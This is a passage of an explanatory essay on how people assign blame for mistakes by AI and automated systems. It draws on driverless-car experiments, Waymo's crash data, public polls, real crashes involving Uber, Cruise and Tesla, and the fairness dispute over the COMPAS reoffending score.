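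However, the experiment asked about responsibility, while Danaher's claim is about punishment. Someone can hold a machine responsible without wanting anyone punished. The questions also offered only two targets, so a participant who thought EMEX2's manufacturer was at fault could not say so, and may have given EMEX2 a high rating as the nearest substitute. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may also wrongly attribute malicious intentions to such a system, or treat it as if it had a mind because that is an easy way to make sense of its behaviour.

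### When the car drives alone

More experiments have studied car crashes, and their results at first seem to conflict. In Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020), *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, 284 people read about a crash and blamed an AI driver more than a human one. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the same in two studies with 198 and 317 participants, each of whom read several stories about mistakes by either human or machine drivers.

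Franklin and colleagues expected people to make allowances for what is hard for each kind of driver. A computer reacts quickly when a drunk person jumps into the road, but it may struggle with an unfamiliar problem, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. In the second study, people did blame drivers less for mistakes in harder situations, with average blame out of 100 at about 73 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. But people blamed machines more than humans in both the unfamiliar and the complex situations.

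Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought the machine slightly more likely to make a mistake, so people don't seem to blame the car more because they expected it to drive better. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that machines can meet it, but they had no data to test this.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, favour a different explanation, that people judge a machine or a person by what they think it should be able to foresee. Their 206 British participants judged six kinds of incident. In five, they blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver and trusted it less. In the sixth, a car passing a stopped bus hit pedestrians crossing in front of it, and participants blamed the human driver more. Most drivers know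 that people may step out near a stopped bus, but participants seem to have doubted that a computer would know this. A second experiment supported the explanation, which implies that people don't always demand more of machines than of humans.

The wording of the stories also matters. Zhang and colleagues told participants that the self-driving system had an "impeccable safety record", which may have made its failure seem worse. They found a similar problem in an experiment by Liu and Du. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* (2021) reports that participants in that experiment assigned more blame when a partly self-driving car's automated system caused a crash than when its human driver did. But the story attributed the system's failure to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness", and people may simply think a broken machine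 is worse than a distracted driver.

In the largest of these experiments, the difference in blame was small and temporary. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to imagine investigating a collision between a taxi and another car. After a vague first description, participants gave a self-driving taxi 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and a human taxi driver 59.8. After they read further evidence, including whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it, average blame rose to 72.9 and no longer differed detectably between car and human. If people respond to real crashes the same way, the extra blame on a self-driving car might be greatest after the first news report, before anyone knows what happened.

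### When a person and a machine share the driving

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars with two drivers. One did the driving while the other watched and could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. Participants gave the driver who erred about 60 points more blame, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the one who didn't, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. (The scores combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility.)

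In other stories, the first driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, though the size of the difference varied a lot.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1: short stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2: short stories | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3: one pedestrian or five must die | 389 | 3.6 points |
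| 4: realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5: the same, with a sample representing the United States | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The last result, a very small difference, is the best guide to American public opinion. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 probably came more from who took part than from what they read.

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was supposed to be watching it. In the second study, a car that drove entirely by itself got 75.6 points of blame for hitting the pedestrian, while a car that made the same mistake with a human supervisor got 59.5. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, found that participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's driving doesn't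 explain why they blamed it less.

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in the scenarios. Studies that find more blame for the machine usually compare a car driving alone with a person driving alone. Awad and Levine found less blame for the machine when a human was also present and also at fault. People can then blame the person in the driving seat for not braking, whereas if the car drives alone they can blame only the car or someone responsible for it.

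People blame the driver of a partially automated car even when the driver could hardly have braked in time. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants accepted that a driver's awareness and ability to intervene had declined, for example because the driver's mind had wandered, but held the driver just as responsible. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to Matthias, a person with too little control is not to blame, but participants apparently considered having a steering wheel enough to make the driver blameworthy.

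Machines may also get more blame than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people were more likely to expect this sacrifice from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more when it didn't make it. The same decision can therefore be acceptable for a person but violate the norm for a robot. This fits the later finding that people expect artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian. The difference in norms also makes dilemmas a poor guide to blame in ordinary crashes, where the driver clearly should have avoided the pedestrian.

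### Makers, owners and scapegoats

Stojilović and colleagues found the largest difference in blame for the taxi company, rather than for the car or driver. Participants gave the company 68.4 points of blame when its taxi drove itself and 34.8 when a human drove. They also blamed the victim slightly more if the other car drove itself, 26.3 points against 20.9.

When people have to divide blame among several parties, they assign little to the machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide 100% of the responsibility in cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and about 8% to the AI. EMEX2's high ratings look less impressive in light of this result, since most people blamed the programmer when they had that option.

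Joo was interested in why some people blame the AI more than others do. One of the incidents took place at Stanford's medical centre in 2020, where only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians received early doses of the Covid vaccine. The centre's leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to a "very complex" algorithm. Joo calls it scapegoating when blame moves to an AI and away from the people responsible for it. (It didn't work completely at Stanford. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs saying that they didn't trust "them".)

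Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much of a mind the AI had, such as the ability to plan or feel emotions. Each extra point was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. The shares had to total 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce the others' combined share, but the programmer's and the government's shares did not fall significantly. This correlation doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI makes people excuse the company, because people who already blamed the AI might have credited it with more of a mind to justify their blame.

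In later experiments, Joo therefore varied how much an AI seemed to have a mind. Some participants read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog, while others read about an AI with no such description. The experiments support the view that perceiving a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more. Many companies give their software a name and a friendly manner, which might have a similar but milder effect.

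Owners are less able to shift blame to a machine. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, asked 179 Americans about a robot that knocks down an intruder in its owner's garden. If the intruder was an elderly neighbour with dementia, participants blamed the owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. If he was a criminal, they praised the robot about 0.7 points more than the owner. A hospital that buys a triage program may similarly be blamed for every patient the program misses and get little credit for those it saves.

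Some people who build self-driving cars also think responsibility belongs to humans. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts about cars that might have to decide whom to kill. Most had worked directly on developing such cars, and three were regulators. Sixteen said without prompting that the car's decisions come from outside it, usually from its designers. One compared the car to a lion, which can kill someone without being moral or immoral. Several wanted a human to approve the decision, or at least the rule behind it. Six worried about opaque systems, and one of them said it would be hard to tell whether a programmer, an ethics committee or someone else had "forced that decision".

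Others preferred to leave the decision to the car, some only if they could see how it had decided. Interviews like these show the range of expert opinion but not how common each view is, since the other 30 experts may have agreed with the sixteen without saying so. Still, people who might themselves be blamed for a fatal crash said that designers make the decisions. They may accept responsibility in principle and still find, after a particular crash, that nobody can say whose decision it was.

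### Whether fear of blame keeps machines out

People could reject a machine because they expect to have nobody to blame, or because they expect to be blamed themselves. Researchers often assume explanations like these, but few have measured them.

Liu and Du's participants assigned more blame for a crash if the automated system caused it, and also judged the crash less acceptable. But people who find a crash unacceptable might still use the car, and the experiment didn't show that blame made the crash seem less acceptable. Zhang and colleagues measured both blame and trust, and found that the car that received more blame was also trusted less. The blame and the distrust could both follow from a belief that the driver should have foreseen the accident.

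By contrast, Franklin and colleagues found that people who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, though trust explained only 2.6% of the variation in blame. Perhaps they expected more of the cars and were more disappointed. If so, strong blame after a crash doesn't always mean people want the machine off the road.

The Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues may be the best evidence that responsibility affects acceptance. People choosing between medical AI systems cared most that physicians kept ultimate responsibility. This suggests that a hospital could make a program more acceptable, without changing its error rate, by saying clearly who answers for its mistakes. But the choices were hypothetical, and respondents may have wanted a responsible physician to catch errors rather than to take the blame.

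Claims about manufacturers are mostly conjecture. Awad and Levine argue that makers who can't predict their liability will charge more for their cars, which will slow adoption. They also worry that juries will excuse the machine whenever a human was also at fault, leaving makers too little reason to improve it. Their colleague Iyad Rahwan makes a similar argument in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. None of their five studies measured prices, sales or jury decisions.

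*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests that blame could lead makers to build systems that intervene too rarely. This is plausible because a backup system gets most of the blame when it wrongly swerves, but shares the blame when it fails to correct a human's mistake. In Awad and Levine's first study, the machine's blame rating was about 83 points for wrongly intervening and 53 for failing to intervene. Suppose a system that intervenes readily would save ten pedestrians and kill one, while a passive system would do neither. Crudely adding up the ratings, the maker of the active system gets 83 points for one death, and the maker of the passive system gets 530 for ten. A company trying to avoid blame would therefore still choose the active system, unless it saved fewer than about 1.6 people for each one it killed. The danger is greater if nobody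 notices that a passive system could have prevented a crash, because then its maker gets no blame.

For professionals, it isn't clear whether avoiding blame favors using a machine or a person. Awad and Levine mention the suspicion that some judges rely too heavily on risk scores because this reduces their responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. An experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) supports the general idea, since people in charge escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine than to a person. Yet General Smith got more blame for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods, so a general who only wanted to protect his reputation would have done better to send the human. Kneer and Christen still call their results consistent with the earlier experiment, because the general got less blame than a human pilot would have.

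A hospital could test the effect on its own staff. It could tell some triage nurses, chosen at random, that the hospital will take responsibility for any mistake they make by following the program, and tell the others that they will be held responsible themselves. If the second group overruled the program more often and, as a result, missed more emergencies or sent more people in needlessly, the hospital would know that fear of blame was making its decisions worse.

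## Systems in use: the safety record of driverless taxis and the public response

Participants in the blame experiments judged invented crashes, but driverless taxis have now had real ones. The company Waymo publishes data on its crashes and mileage, so researchers can compare its crash rate with that of people driving in the same cities.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that the taxis had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

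### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo also reports how many crashes its taxis avoided, so the counts behind the percentages can be calculated. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.82% reduction, human drivers would have had 58 (55/0.9482) and the taxis had three.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
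| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Someone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The first percentage is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. The fleet's long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the true reduction between about 85% and 99%, a large improvement even at the lower end.

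In a September 2026 post, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. This figure assumes that each crash avoided would have injured one person and that a person would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove. Some passengers might instead have taken a train or stayed at home.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers, applies the same method to the taxis' first 56.7 million miles.

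The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same rate as each driver, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Waymo also adjusts for where its taxis drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is four. If the taxis drive 80% of their miles downtown, the fair human benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. A fleet with 4.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers before this adjustment and better after it.

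Finally, by one national estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this step, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The other two rows of the table have no such correction.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver is safer than the benchmark. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The closest substitute it offers is an insurance study covering 25 million miles. In that study, its taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

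### Why deaths alone are harder to compare

Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. At that rate, one would expect only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's taxis have covered.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had then driven about 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. That rate, one per 64 million miles, was worse than the American average. A Waymo was in a third fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Three fatal crashes in roughly 271 million miles is one per 90 million, which is better than average.

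The conclusion changed within a year, and it could easily change again. With only three events, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 31 million miles to one per 438 million. The comparison is also rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes fast rural roads that the taxis don't use.

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks judging deaths separately would take about two billion miles. Grouping them is better than counting serious injuries alone, which would make a car that killed people outright look safe. But the 95% figure doesn't establish that the taxis prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent nonfatal serious injuries.

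### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read companies' reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They judged that the answer was yes or possibly yes for only 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' in the same areas.

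*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the taxis' rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. But the overall reduction in crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the taxis crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample was small. *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as a reportable crash may explain the San Francisco result.

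The IIHS team still had to use Waymo's mileage, and it couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish theirs. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best driverless cars crash less than people do, but that nobody can yet say that about the whole industry.

Empty taxis complicate the comparison with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of driverless crashes and 65.6% of comparable crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 43.8% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen.

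Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only part of the record. An empty taxi puts fewer people at risk, so the public does benefit. But someone deciding whether to ride in one needs the injury rate for occupied cars, which may be higher than the overall rate.

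Most Waymo crashes seem to be other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that happened between August 2025 and March 2026 and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always overcautious ones, such as stopping in a bad place.

However, the companies write these crash reports themselves. Jang compared their descriptions with the federal forms' record of which parts of the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model classifying the crashes from the descriptions gave the same result in only seven. People may read the descriptions more critically, but the wording could mislead them too. When Jang used the contact data instead, driverless cars in the more serious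 rear-end crashes still hit the vehicle in front only about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them.

### Doubts about what the record covers

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless cars. Waymo pointed to the data it publishes for anyone to check. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of those data conceded that outside analysis would be more credible. The IIHS study has since provided some outside analysis, but only for the period up to 2024.

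Liu also objected that the taxis had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark addresses much of this objection by leaving out human driving on freeways and weighting the rest by location. The record therefore supports conclusions about the taxis' safety on city streets in mild weather, but not on snowy freeways.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much help driverless taxis get from remote workers. Waymo says outside auditors have approved its remote assistance programme. A pedestrian has little reason to care whether software or a remote worker prevented a crash, but a regulator does, because the company might not be able to provide the same help to a fleet ten times larger.

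Koopman would restart the count after every major software update, since a bad one could make the whole fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo says it tests each release, and that dividing its miles into smaller groups would leave too few in each for a reliable comparison. Both points are right, so the long-run average is weaker evidence about next month's software than it looks.

One reason for holding machines to a higher standard is that a whole fleet can share the same flaw, and this has already happened with driverless taxis. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its taxis were driving past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its taxis stuck at junctions with dark traffic lights. In 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after a taxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek.

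Crash totals are rising as the fleet grows. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of that fall may be due to a June 2025 rule change that let companies stop reporting many trivial bumps, so injury figures are a better guide to safety.

Safer cars could still add to total crashes if they led people to travel much more. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase driving by 30%, which would raise total crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. This figure understates Waymo's case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its taxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury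 crashes increased.

### Most people still don't want to ride

On these figures, Waymo's taxis are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes, which is better than the four to five times that people demanded in earlier surveys. Yet when Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

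People who distrust driverless taxis may not know their safety record, or may not believe it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports a Cox Automotive survey in which 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's taxis already seem to meet that standard, so some of these people might change their minds if they trusted the evidence. But 61% were uncomfortable with having no human driver, and better crash figures may not reassure them.

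The polling company YouGov asked people in eight countries how they would feel about riding in a self-driving car. These totals combine the "very" and "fairly" answers published in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

| Country | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
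| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

People in most of these countries, including Britain, tended to think that driverless cars would one day drive better than humans. This expectation therefore doesn't always make people want to ride in one.

Opinion looks different in San Francisco, where the taxis are common. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, published by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The poll asked about the cars in general, though, and people who approve of them may not want to ride in one.

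### Whether riding changes people's minds

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The experience of riding may have made people more comfortable, but people who were already comfortable may also have been more likely to try it.

Of 1,000 adults in Pew's survey, about 50 had ridden in a driverless car. Of those riders, 20 were very comfortable with the cars, compared with about 48 of the other 950 adults. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already very comfortable would have been about nine times as likely as the rest to take a ride (20 of 68, against 30 of 932). That is easy to believe, because few people who dread driverless cars will pay to sit in one.

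Cox asked riders directly whether their view of the cars had changed, and 83% said it had improved. This is better evidence that experience matters, although it relies on their memory of what they used to think. Cox's riders may also be unusual, since about one in five of its respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with only one in 20 of Pew's.

An experiment could show whether riding in a driverless taxi reassures nervous people by offering free rides to a random half of a group of them and comparing the two halves afterwards. Riding probably reassures many who try it, but nobody knows whether it would reassure the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be "not at all comfortable".

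### Jobs and safety

More than 60% of Britons told YouGov that driverless cars would have a bad effect on jobs, which Auto Express describes as a greater concern than safety. In the Chronicle's San Francisco poll, self-described progressives were the most sceptical, as 25% were in favour and 30% against, compared with 54% and 10% of moderates. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, said that progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens workers.

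People who worry that driverless cars will cost jobs may still be willing to ride in them. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of an earlier Pew survey of 4,631 Americans, in which about 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs. People with more education or income were more likely to expect economic harm, but also more willing to ride. People may therefore give more weight to jobs when deciding whether a city should allow the taxis, and to safety when deciding whether to ride in one. If so, people who object because taxi drivers would lose work will not change their minds even if the crash rate is very low.

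Bad human driving doesn't seem to push people towards machines. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used 2024 Pew data and found that people who worried more about local drivers rated AI driving slightly better but were less enthusiastic about AI in general. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Who took the blame after real crashes

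In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticized Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the criminal blame fell entirely on the person at the wheel. But watching the road was her job, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat.

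In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, then pulled over to the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. It had no safety driver who could be blamed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Zipper reports that Cruise settled with the victim for roughly $10 million and was fined by state regulators, who also concluded that it had been less than truthful. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

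In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. The car, a Tesla, had run through a junction in Key Largo in 2019 and killed a 22-year-old woman. Its driver had switched on Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Like the participants in Awad and Levine's experiments, the jury blamed the human more when both human and machine had erred. But it still held Tesla liable, although Awad and Levine had feared that juries would let manufacturers off.

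Waymo has not faced a case as serious as these. The Los Angeles Times reports that it did not appear to be at fault in any of its three fatal crashes: a pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo, a motorcyclist's collision with a Waymo in Arizona in 2025, and the pedestrian's death in Dallas. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix in November 2026, and that one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Police are still investigating.

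Waymo's own conduct is more questionable in some less deadly incidents. In October 2025 one of its cars took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In November a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because a Cruise taxi had injured a woman in San Francisco by doing so. If so, a change that would have protected her made the Scottsdale accident worse.

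In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company says that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that a human driver would have hit the child at 14. That comparison starts from the moment the child appeared, but a careful person might already have been driving more slowly, since it was drop-off time and a 15-mile-per-hour school zone began about 40 feet away.

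Waymo told federal regulators about the accident the same day, but most of the public first heard about it the following Wednesday, when the company published a blog post. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) says the timing is not inherently offensive, but that it recalls the discrepancies regulators found in General Motors' reporting of the Cruise accident. Waymo replies that it also gave the details to a local journalist on the day it told regulators. The discrepancies in General Motors' reporting helped end Cruise, so a company's honesty after a crash may affect its survival as much as the crash does.

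### Whether society will accept a death

At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that companies should have to meet a high safety standard, and that Waymo plans on the assumption that a fatal crash will happen. The headline left out the condition that robotaxis reduce deaths overall, which made her remark sound much more callous.

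The earlier cases are mostly evidence against Mawakana's view. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, says that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. But neither Uber nor Cruise had a record of hundreds of millions of miles with few serious injuries, and Cruise had also lost its regulators' trust. San Franciscans experienced both the Cruise accident and the December power cut, yet more than twice as many of them now call the cars a good thing as a bad one. Mawakana could be right about San Francisco but wrong about a city where most people first hear of driverless taxis when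 one kills somebody.

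## Systems in use: automated decisions on bail and welfare

Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers, so much of the debate about them is over how far that record generalizes and whether the public will accept it. Overall accuracy settled much less in the debates over two systems that governments have used on a large scale. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is about equally reliable for black and white defendants, yet it wrongly flags black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare, used tax records of people's yearly income and demanded money that many of them did not owe.

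### A score that is right about two times in three

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) starts with 137 questions that defendants answer after their arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program scores the risk of a new crime from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges use the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, whom to send for treatment and how long a sentence should be. By 2018 COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

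*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with untrained online volunteers, who read seven facts about each defendant, not including race. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* puts accuracy at 67% for the volunteers, with 20 people voting on each defendant, and 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did as well as COMPAS. The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the program's 137 questions concern defendants' needs and aren't used in the prediction, which is a fair correction but doesn't make the score more accurate.

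*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a similar result, with accuracy of 64% for laypeople, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a new statistical model. The laypeople learned after each guess whether they were right. They scored 62% without this feedback, a condition that may be closer to the situation of judges, who could wait years to find out how a defendant behaved. Neither study tested judges, so laypeople are only a rough stand-in for them.

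COMPAS is therefore wrong about 35% of the time, far more than the few errors in 100 that Germans surveyed for *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* would accept. It is also barely more accurate than a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend. Most of these comparisons use records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the American news organization ProPublica. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. At the corrected rate, such a program would be right 63.8% of the time, though it would be useless to a judge.

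### Who gets the false alarms

ProPublica had collected the records to check whether COMPAS was biased. Larson, Mattu and colleagues compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with their arrests over the next two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These predictions were right 61% of the time for crime in general and 20% of the time for violent crime. Both figures are positive predictive values, so they leave out everyone with a low score.

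The predictive value was similar for both races, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. The other error rates were not.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

The company, then called Northpointe, defended the score as unbiased because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica answered that things look very different to a defendant the program wrongly classes as a future criminal. Correcting the dataset lowers the share of reoffenders. If the false positive and false negative rates stay the same, this cuts the 61% to about 52%, but the racial gap in false positives remains.

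### Why the error rates cannot all match

Both sides had their numbers right, and no better programmer could have satisfied them both. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let FNR be the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The score correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that it flags falsely. Only people who don't reoffend can be false positives, and they make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by that gives

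FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in work on the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
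| Reoffenders flagged | 325 of 500 | 260 of 400 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 217 of 500 | 173 of 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

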